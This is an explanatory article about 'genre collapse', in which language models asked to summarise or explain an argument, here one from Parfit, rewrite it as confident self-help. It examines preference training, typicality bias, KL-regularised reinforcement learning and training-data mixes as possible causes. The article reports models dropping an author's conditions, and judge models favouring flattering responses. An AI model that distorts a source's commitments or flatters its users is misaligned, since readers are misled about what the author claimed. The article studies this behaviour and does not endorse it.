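# Genre collapse: when language models turn serious argument into popular self-help

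## What it means for an argument to turn into self-help

People often ask a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, to summarize, edit or explain an article or a chapter. Sometimes the model turns a philosopher's conditional argument into advice, with a lesson for the reader, a few steps to follow and encouragement at the end. Genre collapse is a working name for this kind of change, in which a text moves from its own genre into a more common one that the user didn't request. Whether the user requested the change depends on the brief, meaning what the user asked for, including the intended reader and purpose. If the user wanted a self-help chapter, producing one isn't genre collapse.

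"Genre collapse" is not an established term, and the closest terms in the literature mostly describe large bodies of text. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) warns that widespread reliance on systems whose output tends toward the centre of the distribution could impoverish human understanding. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes output narrower than the training data, such as uniformly positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception. *Cultural Collapse* (Heuser, 2025) examines more than 15,000 AI-generated poems and finds AI cultural output more formulaic and idealised than that of any historical period. Genre collapse concerns whether a single rewrite is still the same kind of text as its source.

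### Register, genre and the marks of self-help

Register is the pattern of wording that goes with a situation of use, such as a journal article or a friendly chat. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (Argamon, 2019), a survey of how computer scientists handle register, adopts this definition from the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad. In the view Argamon reports, register shows in vocabulary and grammar, while genre shows largely in how a whole text is organised. A genre is a kind of text with a purpose and expected parts, such as the methods and results in a research paper or the problem and remedy in a self-help chapter.

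Argamon complains that computing research often uses "genre" and "register" interchangeably. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) still refers to "registers (also known as genres)". The confusion does little harm in most sorting of web pages, but here it would hide the problem. A lecturer who talks through a proof in chatty sentences has changed its register, but it is still a proof as long as every step is there.

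The thesis *Self-improvement books* analyses 40 self-help books and finds that their body chapters present a problem the reader may have, deliver the author's message, recommend practical applications and encourage the reader to apply them. The books use the pronoun "you", imperatives and questions to hold the reader's attention. In every case the thesis examined, stories serve to illustrate the message. Philosophers, by contrast, often invent cases to test whether a claim holds.

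The confident tone needs separate evidence, and Mooney (2017), in *Extremist Capitalism*, supplies some from four get-rich books first published between 1937 and 2007. She finds that the most prominent feature of their argument is assertion. The writers say that proof exists but give none. In *Think and Grow Rich*, for example, Napoleon Hill declares one of his laws of the mind to be as true as two and two making four. The writers also attribute failure to the reader, who either did not want money badly enough or did not follow the rules exactly, so no outcome can count against the rules. Four books are a small sample from a brash part of the genre, and writers of gentler self-help may well hedge more.

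Six marks suggest that an argument has turned into self-help: direct address to "you", a personal problem, a lesson, steps, encouragement and a confident tone. No single mark is enough, since a recipe has steps, a sermon has a lesson, and many good textbooks say "you". Direct address is a matter of register, and the sequence from problem to encouragement is a matter of genre. Confidence is harder to classify because it is also partly a matter of content, as how sure an author is forms part of the claim.

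We can call that content a text's "commitments", meaning the claims it binds its author to, including their conditions, degree of certainty and scope. An author who writes "if A, then perhaps B, for most people" has not committed herself to B, so anyone who reports that she believes B has misrepresented her, even if the report is pleasant to read.

### An argument about the future, and two rewrites

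The invented example that follows is based on an argument in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). Parfit attacks the view that a rational person must be equally concerned about all the parts of his own future. He holds that being the same person over time involves no deep further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity, and that two relations fundamentally matter, psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links.

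Connectedness nearly always weakens over long periods. Suppose a man will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. He has many strong links to the person who will suffer tomorrow and far fewer to the old man he will become. Parfit concludes that the man can rationally care less about the parts of his future to which he is less connected, since connectedness is one of his two reasons for caring about his future. This discount rate applies to the weakening of the links rather than to time itself, so it makes little difference over the next month.

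Parfit then guards against using his argument to excuse harm to one's future self. In his example, a boy starts smoking, knowing and hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. If the argument is right, we can no longer say that all such acts are irrational. Parfit criticizes them as immoral instead, because a harm that would be wrong to inflict on another person is also wrong to inflict on one's own future self.

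Here is a compressed version, written for illustration and not a quotation:

> If our reasons to care about our own future rest on psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees, then it may be rational, other things equal, to care somewhat less about our distant future. Great imprudence may still be wrong.

The two sentences carry six commitments.

1. The condition. Someone who thinks that concern for the future rests on something else, such as a soul, has no reason yet to accept the conclusion.
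2. The degrees. Connectedness can be stronger or weaker, so concern can shade off without ever switching off. Parfit (1973) had called continuity all-or-nothing in its logic, and traced its degrees to the connectedness it involves, which is why the passage names connectedness.
3. The word "may". The passage raises the possibility that lesser concern is rational, and tells nobody to adopt it. Parfit himself is bolder on rationality, holding that such an attitude cannot be irrational, but he agrees that reason does not require it.
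4. The phrase "other things equal". Parfit does not use it at this point, though he allows for what it covers. Elsewhere in the book he says that the value to me of my relation to some resulting person depends also on what that person will be like.
5. The words "somewhat less". Parfit reports that after he changed his mind about personal identity he cared less about his own future, but still much more than about a mere stranger's. He also allows that a discount rate can be too steep.
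6. The reservation about imprudence. The example is milder than its source here, since Parfit says flatly that great imprudence is morally wrong.

Now a rewrite in plain words:

> Suppose the reason to care what happens to you in forty years is that you will still share memories, plans and a character with the person you will be then. You share more of these with yourself next week than with yourself in old age. So, if nothing else makes a difference, it might make sense to care a bit less about the far-off years. But it could still be wrong to wreck your old age for small pleasures now.

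And a rewrite as self-help:

> Your future self is a stranger. Stop letting tomorrow steal your joy. Each morning, write down one worry about the years ahead, then cross it out. You deserve to live now.

The plain version opens with a question and uses "you" throughout, so a crude detector of self-help wording would flag it. It still keeps all six commitments: the condition ("suppose"), the degrees ("more of these"), the caution ("might"), the proviso ("if nothing else makes a difference"), the amount ("a bit less"), and the reservation (the last sentence).

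The self-help version has none of these qualifications. It has no "if", and the word "stranger" leaves no room for degrees. It turns a claim about what may be rational into an order and adds a daily exercise. It also omits the warning about imprudence, so a reader who followed the advice might well do what Parfit calls wrong.

The stranger has a loose source in Parfit, who compares the smoking boy's attitude toward his older self with his attitude toward other people, such as the aged parents of his friends. Parfit uses the comparison to show that the boy wrongs someone, while the self-help version uses it to give permission for imprudence. Bernard Williams, reviewing Parfit's book for the London Review of Books in 1984, warned "feckless readers who hoped to be liberated" that imprudence would turn out to be immoral instead of irrational.

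Popular wording and lost meaning can therefore each occur without the other. The sentence "Rational agents discount the welfare of their distant future selves" would fit in a journal and never uses "you", but it drops the same six commitments. An evaluator who counted pronouns and imperatives would pass that sentence and mark down the plain version, even though the plain version is faithful.

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from across the sciences compared original summaries with versions that a model had simplified. They preferred the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments and for simplicity in 70. The paper still concludes that models can make a text more readable on the surface while making it less faithful to the field. The model had been asked to simplify, so this was not genre collapse, but it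 suggests that asking readers which version they understood better is a poor test of whether the simplified version kept the original meaning.

### What researchers have measured so far

No published study appears to have measured how often language models turn serious arguments into self-help. The closest is *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, in which Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a finding. One was turning a description into a recommendation, as when "OCD patients benefit from CBT" becomes "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients". This is a move toward advice, but advice to a clinician is quite different from self-help. The most common shift they found was from a quantified claim to an unquantified generalisation. The results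 are much stronger evidence of lost scope than of a change in genre.

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who regularly used chatbots for emotional support and found motivational language of the sort common in self-help and advertising in the chats of seven. But these users had come for comfort, so there was no argument to distort. Two other projects studied arguments but measured different things. *CLEAR* (2025) tracks changes in linguistic features such as length, word choice and sentiment when models rewrite argumentative texts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares people's essays with model-edited versions and reports large shifts in style and argument.

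Part of the difficulty may be that self-help doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories. Myntti and colleagues trained models on twelve classes of web text. Self-help is not one of them, and a self-help chapter could plausibly be classed as how-to instructions, opinion or commercial persuasion.

### How a model comes by its habits

Explanations of genre collapse depend on how developers make a chatbot, which they do in two broad stages. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It tries to continue whatever opening it is given, whether from a philosophy paper or a sales letter. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) describes early language models, trained on unfiltered and discordant sources, as having incoherent personalities, which made them bad at conversation but useful for sampling literature from many perspectives.

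Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on examples, preferences and rewards. To produce the preference data, a rater compares two or more answers to the same request and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, developers use those choices to train a scoring system and then adjust the model toward answers that score well. The model can therefore learn whatever raters like, including things they don't notice they like.

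Mode collapse is the loss of variety when a model keeps returning to its few most probable outputs. The overview *Generative AI mode collapse* treats it as a side effect of post-training and gives the example of models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry, or quietly steer unrhymed verse toward rhyme. It persists, on that account, because the typical single answer looks better than before, and the loss shows only across many answers. (Model collapse, despite the name, is a different worry, that models will decay through training on other models' output, and Gwern (2022), in *Model Collapse Won’t Happen*, argues that they will not.)

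The rhyming case comes close to genre collapse, since a favoured form replaces the one the writer supplied. But a model could have genre collapse and lack of variety separately. It might turn Parfit into a hundred quite different self-help passages, which would be genre collapse with plenty of variety. Or it might summarise every philosophy paper accurately in four sober sentences that always follow the same pattern.

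A rewrite might drift toward self-help in particular for three reasons. The first is preference training. If raters favour familiar text among equally correct answers, a tendency known as typicality bias, post-training will push models toward whatever is familiar. The second is the training text, from which the base model may already have learned popular advice as a default way of explaining things. The third is the request itself, since a user who asks for something "engaging" has partly asked for a popular treatment, and human popularisers answer such requests in much the same way. All three explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different expectations. If preference training is the main cause, assistants should show the shift more strongly than their base models. If the training text is the main cause, base models should already show it. If the request is the main cause, a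 more detailed brief should remove most of it.

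## The view that preference training favours familiar text

If typicality bias is real, a rater comparing two summaries of Parfit's argument that both seem correct to her will tend to pick the one that reads like many things she has read before over the one that takes some effort to read.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) turns this suspicion into a mathematical model and tests part of it. The model is meant to explain mode collapse in jokes, stories and simulated conversations, and to motivate a prompt that restores variety. The paper does not discuss genre, so using its model to explain genre collapse is an extension.

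### A taste for typical text

The reward is the score that stands in for a rater's approval during training. Zhang and colleagues write it as a sum:

> reward = true usefulness + α × log P(text) + noise

P(text) is the probability that the base model gives to a text as an answer to the prompt. It serves as a measure of familiarity because a base model gives high probability to text that resembles what people often write. Its logarithm is negative, and closer to zero the more expected the text is. The weight α measures how much the raters favour familiar text. When α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher score, while an α of zero means that familiarity has no effect on the score.

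Zhang and colleagues cite psychology research published between 1968 and 2014 to support the claim that people prefer familiar text. People like things more after mere exposure to them, and judge things more likely when they come to mind easily. They also find text truer and better when it is easy to process, and think less critically about information that fits what they already believe. The effect of ease of processing seems the most worrying of these for a philosophical argument. A sentence with an "if", a "may" and an "other things equal" is harder to read than the same sentence without them, so a rater could see the removal of these three qualifications as an improvement in the writing.

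Zhang and colleagues looked for the preference for familiar text in modern data using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the base version of GLM 4.5. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

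An α of 0.57 is hard to interpret on its own, but in the matched pairs, a response that was more typical by one standard deviation had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of winning, or about a 59% chance in an otherwise even contest. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a user with average tastes picks a response with a perfect score for accuracy over a similar one scored 7 about 57% of the time. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different people and data, but familiarity seems able to influence a choice about as much as a real difference in accuracy.

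A weakness of the HelpSteer test is that correctness is only part of usefulness. Two correct answers can differ in how clear or complete they are, and the clearer one may also be more probable. So some of the measured α could reflect a sensible preference for good explanations.

The same doubt applies more strongly to a second check, in which Zhang and colleagues could not match the paired responses on correctness. They took four preference datasets and counted how often a base model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The rates ran from 51.6% to 61.7% across five base models, where chance would give 50%. The version of *Verbalized Sampling* submitted to the ICLR conference instead interprets the same percentages as evidence that base models already lean toward what people prefer before any preference training. This check can't show whether raters like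 typical answers or whether good answers simply tend to be typical.

The rates were lowest, from 51.6% to 56.4%, on the dataset of summaries, which is the closest of the four to the task of condensing an argument. With 2,500 pairs, the bottom of that range is within sampling error of chance. In another dataset, GPT-4 did the rating instead of people, and the rates were between 57.5% and 60.2%, so developers probably can't avoid the problem by replacing their raters with a model.

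### From the raters' taste to the model's habits

The case for this view depends on training being able to amplify the lean towards familiar text, because 59 to 41 in close contests sounds too mild by itself to change what kind of text a model writes.

Developers usually don't let a model chase reward freely, because it might drift into nonsense that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, and measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If Q is the trained model and β is the weight of the penalty, training tries to maximise

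> average reward − β × KL(Q ‖ P)

where KL(Q ‖ P) is the average of log Q(text) − log P(text) over texts drawn from Q. Writing that average out and collecting terms turns the whole expression into

> −β × the average, over texts drawn from Q, of [log Q(text) − log(P(text) × exp(reward/β))]

Apart from a constant, the average is now itself a KL divergence, this time between Q and a distribution proportional to P(text) × exp(reward/β). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible trained model is

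> Q(text) ∝ P(text) × exp(reward/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This result is older than the work on typicality, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof along the same lines.

Zhang and colleagues then put their own reward into the formula. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) × log P(text)), which is just P(text) raised to the power α/β. The noise in their model depends only on the prompt, so it multiplies every answer by the same factor and drops out. That leaves

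> Q(text) ∝ P(text)^γ × exp(true usefulness/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If there is no preference for typical text, α is 0, γ is 1, and the base probabilities enter the formula unchanged. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the trained model favours the base model's most probable answers even more strongly. If α equals β, for example, γ is 2, and an answer that was three times as probable as another equally useful answer becomes nine times as probable. A lighter penalty means a smaller β, which strengthens this effect.

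A much more useful answer can still win despite being unusual. The exponent matters most when many answers are about equally good, as with jokes about coffee, because familiarity then decides between them. Some summaries of a philosophical argument are worse than others because they are unfaithful, but a rater who hasn't read the original closely may not notice, and the reward is based on her judgment. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, a reward that captured the raters' preferences perfectly would keep their liking for conventional answers.

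### Whether the training method is to blame instead

Several researchers attribute mode collapse to the training method and don't mention raters' taste. They usually suspect the direction of the KL divergence, which gives a different result if the two distributions are swapped.

The derivation above uses reverse KL, which averages over texts that the trained model produces. It penalises the model heavily for producing text that is very improbable under the target distribution, but hardly at all for leaving out text that is probable under it. Forward KL averages over the target's texts instead, so it penalises omissions. If the target has two peaks, or modes, one for scholarly answers and one for self-help, and the model can form only one, then under reverse KL the model concentrates on one peak and leaves out the other. Under forward KL it spreads over both, including the improbable region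 between them. Reverse KL is therefore often called "mode-seeking".

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame this property for the narrowing they see in models trained on problems with checkable answers. They argue that training reinforces the first successful solution the model finds, and the model then stops exploring. When they added a term that imitates forward KL, solution quality on a set of hard optimisation problems rose from 40.1% to 43.9%.

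GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, think the usual picture is misleading. The model in it has to choose a hill only because it is too simple to form two. A large language model is flexible enough to match a target with many hills under either form of KL. The trouble, they argue, is in the target, which the reward, the base model and β define between them, and which often has only one high peak. A model that solved its training problem perfectly would then still lack variety. They show this with a formula for any two texts A and B under the best possible model:

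> log(Q(A)/Q(B)) = log(P(A)/P(B)) + (reward(A) − reward(B))/β

If A and B start out equally probable and A's reward is 0.1 higher, A ends up more than 10^43 times as probable as B when β is 0.001, a setting they call common. If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the ratio stays the same as in the base model, however small the penalty.

I find the second case more telling for genre collapse than the first.

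If raters scored a sober summary and a pep talk equally, and had no preference for typical text, training would not change the relative probabilities of the two. The KL penalty alone therefore can't shift a model from scholarly writing to self-help. Something in the reward has to favour the more common genre, and the typicality term is one candidate.

Real models fall short of the ideal, so part of the older explanation still applies. Dymetman shows that when a model can't reach its target, lowering β pushes it toward a handful of acceptable outputs. His toy example has five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate model matches the ideal distribution almost exactly but gives an invalid output 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is invalid only 2% of the time. With β low enough, training selects the second model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level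 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty only as something that counteracts it.

These accounts may well explain why a model gives the same few solutions to a maths problem, but they don't predict which genre a rewritten argument will end up in. The typicality model predicts this from the base model's probabilities.

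### What sharpening does to a choice between genres

Raising probabilities to a power favours the most probable single texts, which may not belong to the most probable kind of text. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives an example with two-letter texts. The text "ab" has a probability of 40%, while "ba" and "bb" have 25% each, so a text is more likely to start with "b" than with "a". (The numbers add up to 90%, but only their relative sizes matter.) After squaring, "ab" has a weight of 0.16 and the two texts starting with "b" have a combined weight of 0.125, so a text is more likely to start with "a".

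The same thing can happen to genres. The calculation that follows is this reference's own arithmetic with made-up numbers, and Zhang and colleagues do nothing like it. Assume that all the answers are equally useful and that γ is 2. Scholarly answers hold 90% of the base model's probability, spread evenly over 1,000 texts, so each has 0.0009. Self-help holds the other 10%, spread over only 10 texts, so each has 0.01. Squaring gives

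> scholarly: 1,000 × 0.0009² = 0.00081
>
> self-help: 10 × 0.01² = 0.001

Self-help now accounts for 0.001 of the total 0.00181, or about 55%. It has gone from a small minority to a majority because its texts are so alike that each is more probable than any scholarly one. It is unknown whether self-help really is that concentrated, but its books' stock sequence of problem, message, application and encouragement makes it plausible that the genre has fewer ways of saying a thing.

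The outcome depends heavily on where self-help starts:

| Self-help's share in the base model | Share after sharpening (γ = 2) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 55% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% |

When self-help has about 1% of the total probability, a single self-help text is exactly as probable as a single scholarly one, and sharpening doesn't change self-help's share. Sharpening raises that share if it starts above this point and lowers it if it starts below. So if a prompt gives scholarly answers 99.9% of the probability, sharpening almost eliminates self-help.

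Typicality bias predicts not only that assistants will turn arguments into self-help more often than base models, but also when they will do it. They should do it much more often when the brief leaves the genre open, as when a user pastes in a chapter and writes "explain this", than when the brief fixes the genre, as when she asks for a philosophy journal abstract that keeps every condition of the argument. If they did it equally often in both cases, typicality bias would be a poor explanation.

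The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word), while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 200-token answer, the total is 200 times the average, so an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to about 0.003 on the total. β would then also have to be about 0.003 to give γ = 2.

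The per-token average is probably a more realistic measure of taste than whole-text probability. Every added token lowers the probability of the whole text, so raters who rewarded whole-text probability would strongly prefer very short answers. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, only 9% of users prefer shorter responses. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that faithfully sharpening whole-text probability leads to "length degeneracy".

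To redo the genre calculation with averages, suppose self-help is more predictable than scholarly prose by a fixed amount d per token, measured in log-probability. Training then multiplies the odds of self-help by exp(α × d/β). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, a starting share of 10% rises to 38% if each token of self-help is typically 35% more probable (d = 0.3), but only to 13% if each token is 5% more probable. No one seems to have measured this gap for genres, so the model is compatible with both a large shift and a trivial one. If the brief lowers the starting share to 0.1%, even the larger gap raises it only to about 0.6%, so the prediction about open and fixed briefs still holds.

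How typical an answer is also depends on the prompt. P(text) is the probability of an answer given everything the user has typed, so if the prompt contains ten pages of careful philosophy, the most typical answer may be a careful summary. Raters' preference for typical text would then favour answers that preserve the argument. This view can explain how preference training amplifies a tendency toward self-help, but only if the base model already has some of that tendency. Researchers can look for it directly in models such as Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from different stages of training.

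Nobody has tested the typicality model on genre. A test would need answers to the same prompts in both genres, the probabilities of those answers under a base model, and ratings from people who had first checked that the answers were equally faithful. Narrowing is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that models can also be more varied than the human text they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

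### Other features that raters and reward models like

Preference training could also favour self-help more directly, if raters or reward models like some of its features for their own sake. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula implies that, with β at 0.1, adding only 0.22 to the reward for every self-help answer would raise the genre's share of answers from 10% to 50%, even if raters had no preference for typical text.

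In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured preferences for five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as constant as possible. For 100 questions per feature, they then compared the majority choice of three human raters with the choices of four reward models and three judge models (language models that grade other models' output).

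The models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models liked lists about as much as people did, but disagreed with people more than half the time on vagueness and on jargon. The judge models stood out on flattery, choosing the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

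Some of this seems to come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the four reward models' training data, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was rejected. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, which supports the view that they had learned these preferences from examples.

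Three of the features overlap with self-help. Lists suit a sequence of steps, flattery resembles encouragement, and a vague summary of Parfit is likely to leave out the conditions in his argument. There is also some evidence for the confident tone. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites work by Hosking and colleagues in which people overestimated how factual assertive responses were. But Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly used short questions from chatbot users, such as what the health benefits of regular exercise are. Nobody in the experiment had to choose between a faithful rewrite of an argument and one in a popular style.

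Users also disagree about such features more than an average suggests. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* reports that a user with average tastes prefers a response with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the one without, and 46% dislike emoji. A developer who trains one model on pooled ratings may give all users the format that a slim majority likes.

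A preference for particular features would affect text differently from a preference for the typical. Typicality bias should pull a text toward whatever is usual for the prompt, which for a journal abstract is sober prose. A preference for lists and flattery should add them even to an abstract, unless the raters mark them down as out of place. Jargon is harder to fit into either explanation of the shift toward self-help. The reward models preferred it much more strongly than people did, and popular advice mostly avoids it, so this preference would tend to make an argument sound more technical than the original.

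## The view that the training texts set the default

A preference for typical text can only amplify tendencies the base model already has, so those tendencies need an explanation too. The training text is the obvious candidate. Over trillions of tokens, the model's predictions come to follow the frequencies in that text. If popular advice usually follows a request to explain something, the model will tend to answer such a request with popular advice before any rater has expressed a preference.

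The imitation continues in post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. On this view, a model that turns Parfit's arguments into self-help learned to do so from web pages, example answers, or both.

### What the web contains

Myntti and colleagues took their training data from HPLT, a public collection of web text in which a classifier labelled each document by register. They count about 695 billion tokens of informational description in the English part, 545 billion of narrative (mostly news and blogs), 421 billion of advertising and other commercial persuasion, 416 billion of opinion, and 100 billion of how-to instructions.

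These counts don't convert neatly into shares because the categories evidently overlap. One subtype of informational description has 781 billion tokens, more than its parent class. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which introduced the collection, reports that 27.1% of the English data is informational description, 5.4% is opinion and 1.8% is how-to, with 23.6% carrying more than one label. The classifier scored 77% on a standard accuracy measure in the languages it was trained on, and errors of that size could badly distort the total for a class as small as how-to.

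In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers on those labels and used them to sort 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the text, product pages 11.5%, tutorials 3.6%, listicles (such as "top 10" articles) 3.1%, and academic writing 2.7%.

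Neither Wettig and colleagues' formats nor the main HPLT registers have a class for self-help or advice. The HPLT labels also include 25 subregisters, but Myntti and colleagues give counts for only two, news and description. In Wettig and colleagues' scheme, a page about getting over a divorce could be classed as a personal blog, a listicle, a tutorial or professional nonfiction, and its topic could be health or social life. The tutorial category also includes cooking recipes and Khan Academy courses, so its 3.6% share can't be used as an estimate of self-help.

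Philosophy is almost as hard to find. Wettig and colleagues include it in their literature topic, along with literary criticism and linguistics, and that topic makes up 4.9% of the text. They find that topic and format are nearly independent overall. If that held for the literature topic, academic writing on all these subjects together would make up about 0.13% of the corpus.

A model's choice of genre depends on the kind of text that tends to follow a request like the user's, so the amount of self-help on the web doesn't explain why models write it. A model that drew its genre straight from these shares would answer with a blog post or a product page far more often than with a tutorial. Neither scheme measures what kind of text follows such requests.

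### From the web to the training mix

Developers also filter out web pages they consider poor and decide how much of each source to use. Wettig and colleagues worked out how two common quality filters change the mix of formats. FineWeb-Edu favours pages that a model rated educational, and DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

They also trained 512 small models on different mixes to find the one that would most improve results on a given benchmark. They fitted a statistical model to predict the benchmark loss from the mix, then searched for the mix with the lowest predicted loss. The two benchmarks were MMLU, which consists of exam questions in many subjects, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

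| Format | Web text before quality filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext | Mix for MMLU | Mix for HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 26.4% | 31.5% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 5.3% | 20.2% |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 16.8% | 1.9% |

So a developer who wants a model to do well on exam questions might train it on three times as much academic writing as tutorials, and one who wants it to do well on everyday scenes might use ten times as much tutorial text as academic writing. Myntti and colleagues found something similar with their own categories. Their model trained only on how-to text beat almost all their other single-register models on HellaSwag but ranked among the worst on MMLU.

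How much such a choice matters depends on the prompt. Suppose a model can answer only with a tutorial or with academic prose. By Bayes' rule,

> odds of a tutorial = (tutorials ÷ academic writing in the training mix) × (how often tutorials contain such a prompt ÷ how often academic texts do)

If the prompt is equally common in both, the second factor is 1, and the chance of a tutorial is 24% under the MMLU mix and 91% under the HellaSwag mix. But if the prompt includes several pages of philosophy and is, say, 1,000 times more common in academic texts, the chance falls to about 1% even under the HellaSwag mix. The training mix should therefore matter most when the request is short and gives few clues to its genre. The preference view predicts much the same pattern, so finding it wouldn't show which view is right.

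The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) shows these decisions in a real model. Web pages made up about 87% of the tokens its developers collected but 76.1% of those they trained on, while the share of academic PDFs rose from about 10% to 13.6%. The developers balanced the web pages by topic and quality but not by format, so they did not directly choose the proportion of tutorials or listicles.

Their quality filter may matter more than the proportions. They trained it to favour text resembling four collections, including ELI5 (questions and simple explanations from an online forum) and WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot). The base model therefore learned from pages selected partly for their likeness to popular explanations and chatbot answers. If the model favoured self-help, the cause could be the filter rather than the web as a whole.

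Wettig et al. and Myntti et al. judged their models mainly by accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks. Neither group measured which genre the models wrote in, so the claim that the training mix sets a default genre is still an inference.

### What fine-tuning examples add

The best evidence on the example answers comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). They studied 13 published versions (checkpoints) of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summarising, creative writing, maths and code. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured their semantic diversity, or how far apart the answers were in meaning, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together.

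The checkpoints belong to three lineages, all from the same base model:

- *Think* learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, then went through preference training and reinforcement learning.
- *Instruct* began from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from about 2.2 million further examples from a wider set of sources. It then had its own preference training and reinforcement learning.
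- *RL-Zero* skipped both fine-tuning and preference training, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning left Think with 62% less semantic diversity than the base model, and Instruct with 38% less. Preference training removed a further 4% of the base model's diversity in Think and 23% in Instruct. RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order, so the method alone can't explain why they lost diversity at different stages. Instruct strengthens the case because its fine-tuning started from a model that had already been fine-tuned on other examples and kept only 38% of the base model's diversity. Fine-tuning on the new examples raised that to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the number of sources made the difference, since two teachers from related families tend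 to answer alike.

That is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differ in other ways. Instruct's examples leave out the written reasoning that Think's contain, and some of them teach the model to call software functions. Karouzos and colleagues compared existing checkpoints and did not vary one feature of the data at a time.

The preference stage also reduced diversity, and in Instruct it removed more than a third of what remained. It may have removed little in Think only because fine-tuning had left so little to remove. Both lineages ended with similar diversity, 38% of the base model's in Think and 34% in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level.

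RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence than it appears. Most of its variants were trained with rewards for maths, code or following instructions, so they show little about what a reward for pleasing raters would do to a base model. A judge model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred those of Think and Instruct more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories seem to have stayed varied partly because its training changed them little.

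These figures measure variety, not genre, so semantic diversity could fall by the same amount whether training left a model writing only abstracts or only pep talks. Even variety of wording and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions. On the story-writing task, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety was also not worth keeping. Summarising lost more semantic diversity than any other kind of task, but the summaries scored better with a judge model. On two sets of news articles, their win rates rose from 26–48% for the base model to 83–95% for Think and Instruct.

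For genre collapse, the study mainly shows that example answers can strongly affect how much a model's outputs narrow. If those answers tend to explain things in steps and end with encouragement, the model could learn to do the same even if no rater preferred it. To find out whether the example answers follow this pattern, someone would have to classify them by genre.

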